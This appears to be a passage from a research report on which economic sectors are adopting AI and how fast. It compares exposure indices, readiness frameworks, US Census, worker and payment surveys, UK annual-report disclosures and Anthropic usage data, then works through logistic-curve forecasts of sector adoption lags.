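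Other researchers have built scores specifically for agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* uses a 2026 index by Tomei and Teeselink that rates how suitable each task is for automation through reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by trial and error. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) averaged several scores over the jobs that firms advertised between July and September 2025. Scores built for agents predicted how the firms' job postings grew over the next six and nine months. Older scores, including those of 2023, had no significant effect once the regression included the agent scores. This suggests that the agent scores capture something the older ones miss, though the study measured job postings, not the use of AI.

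In *The OECD AI exposure measure*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares AI's abilities in nine cognitive, social and physical areas with everything an occupation demands. It calls the difference a capability gap, and a smaller gap means higher exposure. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the gap is 2.0 for production occupations, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal and teaching occupations, and 6.4 for social services.

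This almost reverses the order from task ratings. Legal occupations are one of only two large groups whose exposure rose when Mouchel and colleagues re-rated them, yet they have one of the widest capability gaps on the OECD measure. Factory jobs score low on exposure to language models, but the OECD measure also covers robots and machine vision. It also takes into account the judgement and responsibility a lawyer's job requires, whereas a task rating records only time savings, such as a contract taking half as long to draft. Task ratings suit forecasts of which sectors will use AI as a tool, while the capability gap suits forecasts of where AI could take over whole jobs.

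### Checking the scores against adoption

*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five exposure indices predicted AI use in 2,799 Danish firms. It calculated each firm's exposure from the jobs it had in 2015, well before most of the firms could have adopted AI, and compared this with their use of "core AI" (machine learning, language processing, machine vision or voice recognition) in 2023 and 2024. Michael Webb's index matches the text of AI patents to job tasks. Two versions of an index by Edward Felten and colleagues link AI's progress on benchmark tests to the abilities that jobs need. The 2023 index by Eloundou and colleagues measures exposure to language models. The index by Erik Engberg and colleagues tracks benchmark progress year by year.

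| Index | Change in chance of adoption per standard deviation of exposure (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Webb (2019) | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| Felten (2018) | −2.8 | 1.8 |
| Felten (2021) | +6.9 | 3.8 |
| Eloundou (2023) | +3.8 | 2.6 |
| Engberg (2024) | +8.9 | 3.2 |

Only the estimate for the Engberg index is clearly different from zero, and the one for the 2021 Felten index is borderline. The Engberg index's lead over the others is not large relative to the standard errors, and three of the people who built it also wrote the Danish study. The test also disadvantaged the Eloundou index, which covers language models, because the outcome did not include generative AI. More importantly, the regression compares firms within the same sector and province, so it can show whether a retailer with more exposed jobs adopts before other retailers, but not whether exposure ranks the sectors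 correctly.

Falck and Roehe tested the order of sectors against a Bundesbank survey from the second quarter of 2024. The share of German firms that used AI or planned to by the end of the year was strongly correlated with their sector's exposure on the 2023 scores. The correlation was considerably stronger for an occupation's marginal skills than for its core skills, so firms seem to have started by using AI for the less central parts of people's jobs. Only 3% of German firms used AI comprehensively at the time, so the result is about first use, and sectors could absorb AI in a different order.

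Several other checks use records of Claude conversations, and these are partly circular. In Anthropic's measure of observed use, described in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a task gets zero if it makes up less than 0.0025% of Claude's traffic or if the 2023 scores rated it below 0.5. Even a task people used Claude for every day would count as unused if GPT-4 had judged it unsuitable in 2023. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a measure built this way cannot be independent evidence of adoption. Across occupations, Mouchel and colleagues' new index has a correlation of 0.69 with this measure, against 0.64 for the 2023 scores, but the two rank occupations by use about equally well. The new index counts about a quarter of the tasks with recorded Claude use as unexposed.

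*The Iceberg Index* (2025) compares exposure in computing and technology tasks with Claude use across the 50 American states. Exposure was higher than use in 18% of states and lower in 13%, which the paper presents as a sign that exposure comes before adoption. But the difference is only two or three states, and a comparison at one date cannot show which came first.

Some of the newest indices have not been tested against actual use. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scores how far agents could carry out 236 occupations from end to end, and supports its scores by their correlation with older indices, including 0.84 with one of Felten's. But indices that agree closely can still all be wrong about adoption. Nobody appears to have tested the OECD's capability gap against later adoption either.

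### Where potential and use part company

*A sectoral taxonomy of AI intensity* (2024), by Flavio Calvino and three colleagues at the OECD, keeps potential and use separate. It describes each sector with four indicators:

- talent, the share of online job vacancies that are AI-related
- innovation, the share of patents that are AI-related
- exposure, a measure of how far AI could affect the sector's tasks, allowing for barriers such as cost and regulation
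- adoption, the share of firms that use AI

IT services, media and telecommunications rank high on AI specialists, AI patents, tasks suited to AI, and AI use. Scientific research also scores high overall. Construction scores low on all four measures, since AI can help plan shifts and order materials but cannot yet pour concrete. The sectors in between are more useful for forecasting. Computer and electronics manufacturing has AI specialists, patents and plenty of suitable tasks, but did not use AI widely. The OECD suggests that these firms may struggle to connect AI to their existing automation systems. Pharmaceutical companies hire many AI specialists but patent little AI, perhaps because their specialists adapt other people's systems. They also used AI less than the leading sectors did.

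Makers of cars and other transport equipment are among the most digital manufacturers, but they have relatively low AI exposure and few AI patents. The wood and paper industry is also fairly digital and has low AI scores. These cases weaken the rule of thumb, drawn from the history of computing, that sectors with more IT will adopt AI first. A car plant's computers mostly run machines, so a language model is less useful there than in an office where most work involves documents.

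A gap between exposure and use can mean that a sector is adopting late or that something will keep its use low permanently. The OECD takes the more hopeful view of the gap in electronics, describing it as an opportunity for companies to overtake their competitors. The indicators alone can't distinguish these two cases while adoption is low. A score that combines all four indicators is also not useful for forecasting adoption, because adoption is one of the four.

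### Readiness frameworks

*Decoding AI Diffusion* (Hodak, Lakhani and Cheng, 2025), a report for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, lists fifteen factors, in five categories, that should speed up or slow down a sector's uptake of transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI that changes society as much as past industrial revolutions did.

| Category | Speeds adoption | Slows adoption |
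|---|---|---|
| Technological readiness | Digital maturity; many suitable AI tools | Dependence on other technologies, such as robots, that may be immature |
| Workforce | AI skills | Resistance to change; strong labour representation |
| Investment | Private funding; public funding; the industry's own spending | |
| Markets and competition | Rivalry; labour shortages and rising wages; growing demand | |
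| Regulation | | Existing rules; strict enforcement; new AI laws |

Hodak and colleagues apply the framework to two businesses that official statistics classify as finance. High-frequency trading firms use programs to buy and sell securities within fractions of a second. Their work is already digital, they employ AI specialists, and they compete on speed, so Hodak and colleagues expect AI to take over most of the labour while people set strategy and monitor risks. The main obstacle is that regulators may want explanations of what the algorithms do. Retail banks also spend heavily on AI, and their customers want personalised digital services, but they have old IT systems, heavy regulation, cautious cultures and fewer AI specialists. Hodak and colleagues expect AI to automate their back offices and assist their advisers, while core banking systems change slowly.

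A single rank for "finance" would hide two very different forecasts. The comparison is a weak test of the framework, because high-frequency trading was already automated and almost any method would have ranked it first. The framework also doesn't weight its factors, so it cannot rank a sector with excellent data and strict regulation against one with poor data and light regulation. Hodak and colleagues leave weighted indices to future research.

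*Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, places the actual uses of AI in four sectors as of September 2025 on a scale of increasing capability. Most uses in health care, finance and energy were at the lower levels. Some financial systems for trading, risk management and customer service were beginning to show higher capabilities, and the study, like the Convergence report, finds large differences within finance. Transport had made some progress towards vehicles that operate by themselves for long periods. The study gives no dates for later stages.

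### What predicts adoption among firms

Data on individual firms can be used to check some of these factors. In the Danish surveys, which covered private firms with at least five employees, 31% used core AI, and about half used generative AI in 2024. Pulito and colleagues counted the further 23% who did not know whether they used core AI as non-users. Larger firms and firms with more digital records were more likely to use each kind of AI. A firm with 10% more employees was about half a percentage point more likely to use core AI. The researchers also scored how much of its business information each firm kept in digital form, and a firm one standard deviation higher was 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use core AI.

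Firms with more graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) were more likely to use core AI, and firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. On this evidence, generative AI should reach law, media and administration earlier than past technologies did, while engineering firms have an advantage in machine learning. The split is not clean, because firms with more non-STEM graduates were also more likely to use core AI, and the link between STEM graduates and core AI was no longer statistically significant once the regression included the shares of women and immigrants among the staff.

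Among firms that had started using these technologies, larger firms and those with digital records still tended to use more of them, but staff education no longer predicted how many a firm used. Higher wages and foreign ownership were associated with broader use of core AI. Reliance on cloud services was not, although it strongly predicted whether a firm started.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025, using surveys that ask firms what stops them from adopting AI. They sorted the answers into three groups: cost, legal and ethical worries, and "mismatch", which covers missing data, missing expertise, incompatible systems and the belief that AI would not be useful. Mismatch had the strongest negative link with adoption, and that link grew over the period while the other two faded. They acknowledge that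 adoption may also affect reported mismatch, because firms may notice gaps in their data only after they start using AI. If the trend is real, better records and easier connections to old software will help the lagging sectors more than cheaper models will.

The EU study supports several factors in the Convergence framework. ICT training, managerial know-how and government support for innovation were associated with more adoption. Heavy regulation of digital markets and rules that limit competition among suppliers, such as energy and telecommunications companies, were associated with less. Strict rules on hiring and firing held back adoption in industries with high staff turnover. Under the framework, strong labour representation should also slow adoption, but in Denmark the share of union members made no consistent difference.

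Adoption was also higher where most workers were aged 25 to 49 than where most were younger or older. The pattern was weaker in industries highly exposed to AI. Cette and colleagues suggest that AI may even out skill differences there.

Larger firms are also more likely to use AI in other countries. *AI, human capital and productivity* (Calvino, 2026) summarises official surveys from 15 countries, in which firms with 250 or more employees were between 5 and 37 percentage points more likely to use AI than the smallest firms in the same sector. French data suggest that employing ICT engineers causes firms to adopt predictive AI, including outside the ICT industry.

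All these regressions first remove the average difference between sectors, so they explain why one retailer adopts before another, or why banks in one country adopt before banks in another. A forecaster who uses them to rank retail against banking has to assume that the same traits also matter between sectors. The Danish data give some reason to doubt this. When Pulito and colleagues analysed each sector separately, digital records and STEM graduates predicted core AI use in manufacturing and knowledge-intensive business services, but neither was a significant predictor in trade and transport.

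## Which sectors use AI now

About a quarter of American firms reported using AI in the autumn of 2026. Surveys of firms and of workers both find the most use in information, professional services and finance. Their results differ more for manufacturing, and they show little about how much work AI does at the firms that report using it. Better evidence on this comes from AI companies, which record what customers do with their products and have published figures on their own use.

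### What American firms report

The largest source is a Census Bureau survey of business conditions that runs every two weeks. Its sample is about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Each panel receives the survey every 12 weeks for a year. The sample represents all American businesses with employees, except farms. One person answers for the whole firm, and about a tenth of respondents say they don't know whether it uses AI.

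The Bureau asked firms extra questions about AI between November 2025 and February 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a response rate of about 10%, or some 117,000 businesses. A sample that large keeps random error small, but the results would still be biased if firms that use AI were more or less likely than others to respond.

The Bureau has also changed its main question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers marketing and accounts. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old question. The share was 17.3% that November under the new one, so most of the autumn jump came from the change in wording.

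The new question raised some sectors' figures much more than others'. The Federal Reserve's comparison implies that the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing, so the ratio between the two sectors fell from nearly five to less than three. Many manufacturers evidently use AI in the office rather than on the production line. This fits the answers about particular functions. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT, while production, distribution and sourcing come last.

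The second change came on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with a presidential order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) compares all three wordings. The second change has made little visible difference so far. The national share was 24.6% in the last survey before it and 24.2% in the first one after, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running copy of the Census figures kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. Health care fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but its share had moved by three points between surveys earlier in the year with no change in wording, so the fall may be noise.

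Counting every firm equally gives a lower rate of AI use than weighting firms by employment, because large firms use AI more and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but the share was 32% when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted each firm by its number of employees. By early October 2026, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 23% of firms with fewer than 20, according to Willison's averages over six surveys.

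AI use varies even more by sector than by firm size. At the end of 2025, the share of firms using AI ranged from 8% in accommodation and food services to 37% in information. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50 to 60%.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7% of information firms, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms, and around 14% of retail firms were using AI in the survey that ended on 3 May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms. The shares for information and finance had not changed significantly since December. The national share had reached 25.0% by the two weeks ending 1 November, so the shares in all three sectors have probably risen too.

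Health care is almost exactly average, at 25.3% in the same two weeks. The sector includes social assistance, such as child care, and use varies a good deal within it. Nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Education is in a leading group with information, professional services and finance, well ahead of the rest, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which charts the national figures. Manufacturing is in the lower half, and agriculture (excluding farms), transport and construction lag behind.

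The information sector has ranked first in AI use for three years, since the U.S. Census Bureau first asked about it in autumn 2023. At that time, 13.8% of information firms used AI to produce goods or services, against 3.8% of all firms, according to the Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). By contrast, early rankings by computer use were unstable, as the industry histories showed.

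### Workers, payments and annual reports

The Real-Time Population Survey covers workers instead of firms, and its questions on generative AI usually get 5,000 to 6,000 responses each quarter. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 12% had used it every day of the previous week. Among five large sectors, use was highest in finance (63%) and professional services (62%), according to the Federal Reserve's note on the survey. A footnote gives a higher figure for information, 70%. Each sector has too few respondents for the one-point gap between finance and professional services to be meaningful.

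AI use grew fastest in manufacturing of the five sectors, rising 14.5 points in a year to about 40% of workers. That is more than three times the share of manufacturing firms that reported using AI at about the same time. Some of the gap arises because the Census survey counts firms and the other survey counts workers. About 90% of replies to the Census survey come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, which employ only 27% of American workers. A machine shop with five staff counts as much in that survey as a car maker, but a survey of workers reaches far more people at the car maker.

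Payment records measure adoption without relying on anyone's memory. Ramp, a corporate card company, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product or service during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of a sample of more than 85,000 businesses met this definition in September 2026, over twice the Census figure. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and they may well be quicker than average to buy new software.

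The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data to rank seven industries by AI use: information, finance and insurance, manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and accommodation and food services. It does not rank professional services or education. Manufacturing is ahead of health care, but the Census survey reverses that order, possibly because Ramp's index doesn't count free tools or AI features inside other software. A hospital whose records system came with an AI assistant would not appear as a buyer of AI.

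British evidence comes from *The AI Risk Observatory*, for which Bart Jaworski and Andrew Sutton collected 9,821 annual reports published by 1,362 listed companies between 2020 and early 2026. They searched the reports for AI terms, then had a language model label each matching passage as describing adoption, a risk, a supplier or actual harm. A passage counted as adoption only if the company was already using or testing AI, or supplying it to clients, not if it only planned to.

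The share of company reports that disclosed AI adoption rose from 13.8% in 2020 to 45.2% in 2025. In 2025 it was 79% for communications companies, 57% for transport, 45% for finance, 38% for health and 21% for energy. Large companies disclosed adoption more often, in 80% of reports from the FTSE 100 (the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange) compared with 30% of those from AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies.

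These sector shares are rough and probably too high. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with 474 passages that a person had checked. The model found 97% of the passages that described adoption, but only 57% of the passages it labelled as adoption were correct. The error in the sector shares is smaller than that because one correct passage is enough for a report to count. Some sectors also have very few reports, such as data infrastructure, which has 20, so a single report moves its share by five points. Energy has 140, so its low share is a more reliable measure of disclosure, but it could mean either that energy companies use less AI or that they write less about it.

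The finance sector appears to use AI much less in Britain than in America, probably because of which companies are in the sample. Of the 461 finance companies, 292 are investment funds, which have little day-to-day work to hand to an AI system.

The reports are almost useless for finding accidents. The model labelled passages in seven reports as describing harm from AI, but Jaworski and Sutton read those passages and found that only four of the reports described something that had happened.

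### The rankings side by side

The table puts the four kinds of evidence together. The shares of firms are averages over four surveys at the end of 2025, except for retail, which is from May 2026. The manufacturing figures are calculated from the changes the Federal Reserve reports, and the health care figure is an average of Kent Applied's data.

| Sector | US firms using AI (%) | US workers using generative AI (%) | Rank by payments to AI companies | UK annual reports disclosing AI use (%) |
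|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37 | 70 | 1 | 79 (communications), 55 (data infrastructure) |
| Professional services | 33 | 62 | | |
| Finance | 30 | 63 | 2 | 45 |
| Real estate | 24 | 58 | | |
| Health care | 20 | | 5 | 38 |
| Retail | 14 | | 4 | |
| Wholesale | 13 | 48 | | |
| Manufacturing | 12 | 40 | 3 | 54 (chemicals) |
| Accommodation and food services | 8 | 21 | 7 | |
| Construction | | | 6 | |
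| Transport | | | | 57 |
| Energy | | | | 21 |

The two American surveys rank sectors in almost the same order, even though one covers firms' use of any kind of AI and the other covers workers' use of generative AI. They differ only on finance and professional services, which are nearly tied. But the gaps between sectors are much narrower among workers. Information firms are about three times as likely as wholesalers to use AI, while information workers are only about one and a half times as likely as wholesale workers to do so. Almost half of wholesale workers already had some experience with AI, so a forecast based only on the firm survey would understate how much the sector uses it.

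The British figures are unusual in that transport companies disclose adoption more often than finance companies do. In America, transport is among the sectors that lag. The British data cover only listed companies, so they leave out the kind of small haulage and taxi firms that lower the adoption rate when all American transport businesses are counted.

### How deeply firms and workers use AI

A firm that wrote one advert with a chatbot and a firm that handles its customer service through AI agents would both answer yes to the Census question. Answers to the Bureau's extra questions show that most use is limited. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer, and 66% used it only to help employees with their tasks. About 10% had used it to replace a task employees did, and 16% to replace software or equipment.

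Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares two rounds of the Census survey. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% of answers were that AI had made no difference to the number of employees, and two years later 95.7% were. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Information was the only sector in which fewer than 92% reported no change.

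Usage records show in more detail what people do with AI, though they classify work by task and occupation, not by sector. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that computing and mathematical work made up roughly 30% of Claude use, while those occupations account for 4% of American jobs. Transport, construction and food preparation were all under-represented. Use is also concentrated in a few tasks. In January of that year, Anthropic reported that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude's website, up from 23% in the previous edition.

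Some of the software share comes from outside the software industry. In a survey of Claude users launched in April 2026, Anthropic linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' usage records. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers were mostly using Claude for other tasks. If a hospital manager asks Claude for a script to tidy a spreadsheet, the session counts as computing, not health care. Usage records therefore probably exaggerate how much AI use takes place in software companies, though not how much of it is software work.

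How much people delegate to AI depends on the product. Anthropic had a model rate how much was left to Claude's own judgement in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Conversations in Claude Code, its agent for programming, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in its chat assistant and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. For blog posts, the typical exchange in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the typical session in Claude Code had a single prompt. The gap persisted among sessions that ran on the same model, so better models alone do not explain it.

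Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more to it than people who chat with it on the website. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation, meaning Claude did the task with little human input, compared with about 50% of website use. Coding's share of use was about 8 percentage points higher among these businesses than on the website, and education's share was 8 points lower, according to slides from Anthropic. So a sector whose firms have programmers can automate work that a sector relying on chat does partly by hand. The slides don't divide the business customers by sector.

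Another measure of depth is the amount of computing each conversation uses, which rises with pay. Work conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those on tasks from the worst-paid third. The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but a typical conversation on a pharmacist's task used about a twentieth as many tokens. Token counts are a poor way to compare health care with software, because building an app takes far more computing than answering a question about a drug, however valuable the answer is.

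AI use is similarly concentrated by country. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In 2025 Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6, Australia and New Zealand 4.1 each, and South Korea 3.7. The same calculation within the United States gave 3.8 for both Washington, DC, and Utah, and 2.1 for California. These scores cover only Claude users, who may not be typical of AI users in general.

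In Anthropic's survey, respondents in poorer countries also put the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own about 10 percentage points higher than respondents in rich countries did. The respondents already use Claude often, and they were estimating which tasks AI could do, not which it does.

### AI companies as users of AI

AI use has gone deepest in software, and AI companies are further along than any other group with published figures. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

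*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) measures the same shift in hours. By August 2026, AI agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The change had spread beyond programming. Sales staff closed more sales each, and the company processed more contracts. Individual employees also produced more as they took up new AI tools, which is better evidence of the tools' effect than a comparison between keen and reluctant users.

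Agents now produce more than people can check. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement. Junior roles have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. These changes meet the definition of absorption because they affect how people do the work.

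Anthropic is unusual, though, because it sells the product it is measuring, can give staff as much of it as they want, and is too young to have many old systems to replace. A bank or a hospital could buy the same model and get much less from it. Volume of code also tends to overstate output, because a team can easily write 45 times as much code without producing 45 times as much useful work.

There are fewer figures for the rest of the software industry, but they show the same pattern. In the Census survey, 34% of information-sector firms that use generative AI use it to write or fix code, as do 24% of those in professional and technical services. Official statistics split the software industry between these two sectors. They count software publishers under information, and computer services firms under professional services, along with lawyers and accountants. Programmers may therefore account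 for some of the high rate in professional services. According to the Federal Reserve's note, the published data don't show how the groups within that sector differ.

### What the figures leave out

The Census survey covers businesses, so it leaves out government, including the armed forces, the police and the public schools that most American children attend. Education's high rank in the survey therefore mostly reflects private colleges, tutoring companies and similar organizations. The survey also leaves out farms and self-employed people without employees. The worker survey includes public employees but doesn't show what each agency does with AI.

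The main public record of AI use in the US government is the inventory that the first Trump administration required of federal agencies in 2020. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, finds that the scale and pace of use still vary widely between agencies. The 22 British reports in the defence sector, half of which disclose using AI, come from listed companies, not from the armed forces. None of these sources measures military use, so a ranking based on them can't include the military, even though errors there could kill people.

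Staff may also use AI without their employers knowing. In the Census survey, 17.9% of firms said the business used AI, but 22.6% said their employees used it for work tasks. Even the higher figure includes only use that someone at the firm knew about and reported. Unreported use could help explain why AI use differs less between sectors when measured among workers than among firms, since an employee of a wholesaler can open a chatbot whether or not the company has a policy on AI.

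According to the Federal Reserve's note, unapproved use probably doesn't explain much of the gap between surveys now, because executives themselves report high rates of adoption. The note attributes more of the gap to the many small firms in the Census sample. But employees at large firms can also use AI without it appearing in the firm's survey answers, and an AI incident in a sector that appears to use little AI might begin with this unreported use.

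Sector boundaries also hide some AI use. Drug companies count as manufacturers, and life science research firms as professional services. Both probably use AI heavily, so health care in the everyday sense uses more AI than the official health care sector. Forecasting the risks of AI in medicine would therefore require combining parts of three sectors.

### Predicted and observed order

Exposure scores fit the order in which sectors are adopting AI better than the other prediction methods do. Falck and Roehe's scores put information in the first tier, finance and professional services in the second, and manufacturing, construction, and hotels and restaurants in the third. These tiers rank 11 pairs of sectors, and the Census data match all 11 rankings.

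The score is less impressive than it sounds. A forecaster with no task ratings could have got nine of the 11 right just by knowing that language models work with text and ranking office work ahead of physical work. That forecaster would have had no view on the other two. The ratings also date from 2023, and the information sector was already leading in the Census results that autumn, so there was little time for the ratings to predict anything.

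The OECD's capability gap measure shows AI closest to matching workers in factories, but manufacturers are among the less likely firms to use AI, while professional services and private education are among the most likely. The measure might predict adoption better later, because it is about AI taking over whole jobs, which few firms have tried.

The history of computing correctly predicts which sectors are fastest and slowest to adopt AI. Information and finance were early and heavy users of computers and now lead in AI, while construction is slow again. That history is a poorer guide to sectors whose rank has changed, such as transport. Warehousing and water transport joined the leaders when businesses adopted the internet, but transport is now among the slowest American sectors to adopt AI.

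The adoption lags that economists estimated across countries are a poor guide to which sectors use AI now. Grouped by sector, they would put medicine first, but health care's use of AI is close to the American average and far below the information sector's. Health care is ahead of manufacturing and transport, as the lags would suggest, but this is probably luck, because the lags mostly reflect when people invented each technology.

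Complexity scores based on exports do not cover the leading sectors, which are all services. Scores based on British jobs match the broad pattern of AI use, with finance and law near the top and heavy industry near the bottom. But that method tends to rank education low, and education is one of the four leading sectors in the Census data.

Across countries, complexity predicts AI use only moderately well. Singapore and South Korea rank in the top five for both export complexity and Claude use per person, but Australia and New Zealand are also in the top five for Claude use per person, although they export mostly minerals and food. Mandon found Singapore, South Korea and Australia, among other rich countries, better prepared for AI than their complexity predicted, so something else, perhaps policy or the mix of jobs, is probably helping them.

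None of the methods predicted the results for manufacturing. A low share of manufacturers use AI, but use is growing fast among the sector's workers, the sector ranks third in payments for AI, and its firms use ChatGPT more intensively than OpenAI's other business customers. Each method ranks sectors by a single number, so it can't represent a sector where a few firms use AI heavily and many don't use it. Testing the methods on depth of use would require a measure of how much work AI does in each sector, comparable across sectors as different as manufacturing and law, and nobody seems to publish one.

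## Forecasts of how fast each sector will adopt AI

To estimate when a sector will adopt AI, a forecaster needs to know what share of its firms use AI now, how fast that share is rising, and where it will stop. Surveys measure the current share. Forecasters take the speed from a few years of AI data or from the history of older technologies, and they mostly guess where the share will stop. Nearly all published forecasts cover whole economies, so anyone who wants a date for a single sector usually has to calculate it themselves.

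### A worked example

The logistic curve becomes a straight line if one plots log-odds instead of shares. The odds are the share of firms that have adopted divided by the share that still could, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. With speed $b$ and ceiling $K$, the time a sector takes to go from share $P_0$ to share $P_1$ is:

$$T = \frac{1}{b}\left[\ln\frac{P_1}{K-P_1} - \ln\frac{P_0}{K-P_0}\right]$$

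Suppose that 40% of firms in sector A use AI and 10% in sector B, that both sectors could reach 100%, and that log-odds rise by 0.6 a year in both. The log-odds are ln(40/60) = −0.41 for sector A and ln(10/90) = −2.20 for sector B. B needs $1.79/0.6$, or about three years, to reach A's current level. It stays about three years behind A, although the gap in percentage points widens from 30 to 42 before it narrows.

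If B's ceiling is 50%, perhaps because half of its firms do only physical work, the odds compare the firms that have adopted with only those that still could. They are 10/40 today and will be 40/10 when B reaches 40%, so their logarithms are −1.39 and 1.39. B needs $2.77/0.6$, or about 4.6 years, to reach A's present share. It will never reach 60%, which A passes in less than a year and a half.

The ceiling would be hard to detect in current data. B's share would be growing by 5.4 points a year without it and by 4.8 points with it, and that 0.6-point difference is smaller than the noise in most surveys of a single sector.

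The ceiling may also rise over time. *Toward a new AI winter?* models this by having each technology grow logistically towards a ceiling that increases as related technologies develop. If B's ceiling started at 50% and rose by ten percentage points a year, because better software or robots let AI do more of its work, B would need about 3.4 years.

### Applying it to American sectors

A speed of 0.6 is close to how fast adoption has recently grown. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* quotes Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, a rise in log-odds of about 0.55 a year. On the broader question that the Census Bureau has asked since November 2025, the share rose from about 17% to 25% in a year, a rise in log-odds of about 0.47.

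The table shows how many years each sector would need to reach 37%, the information sector's share at the end of 2025. It applies a speed of 0.5 to the Census shares for that date.

| Sector | Share using AI, end of 2025 | Years to reach 37%, no ceiling | Years to reach 37%, ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Health care | 20% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Wholesale | 13% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
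| Manufacturing | 12% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 3.8 | 5.4 |

Health care's adoption share was forecast to reach about 28% by the start of November 2026 with no ceiling on adoption, or 25% with a ceiling of 50%. Surveys around that date put the share between 24.6% and 27.6%, so this small early check is consistent with both forecasts.

The assumption that every sector moves at the same speed is also doubtful. The information sector's share rose from 13.8% in autumn 2023 to about 25% in August 2025, a speed of 0.4, compared with an average of 0.55 for all firms. The leading sector may be slowing because it has a ceiling well below 100%, or the others may be catching up by copying it. The lags in the table would be shorter if the others are catching up, and longer if every sector has a ceiling.

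### Deeper use takes longer

These dates mark when a firm first says in a survey that it uses AI. For large companies, there is also some evidence on how deeply they use it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) places each firm on a five-step scale: no mention of AI, exploration, pilot, use in production, and deep integration. The table combines the top two steps and also shows deep integration separately.

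| Group | In production or deeper, 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Deep integration, 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 16.3% | 36.0% | 61.8% | 14.9% | 25.3% | 50.0% |
| Finance | 2.0% | 9.6% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| All other | 2.0% | 6.2% | 16.6% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% |

Technology firms passed finance's 2025 level of production use around mid-2022, so finance was about two and a half years behind. The remaining sectors were about three years behind, much like sector B. Technology firms were already well past the other sectors' 2025 level of deep integration when the data begin, so the lag there is more than four years.

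In 2025, 67.9% of financial firms were at the pilot step, a larger share than in either of the other groups. The share with deep integration had fallen from 9.4% a year earlier, but the percentages imply a group of only about 53 firms, so the fall was from five firms to two. The score also depends on how much companies write about AI, because its lowest step is "no mention", and technology companies have a commercial reason to write about it.

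### Speeds from earlier technologies

Because AI has such a short record, economists often base forecasts of its adoption on how fast older technologies spread. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, estimates how much AI will raise incomes over ten years at three speeds of adoption. The slow case is based on electricity, which had reached 23% of US firms ten years after it became easy to use. The medium case uses the equivalent US figure for computers and the internet, 40%, and the fast case uses the figure for mobile phones, 60%. The fast case is the least comparable because the mobile phone figure counts people rather than firms.

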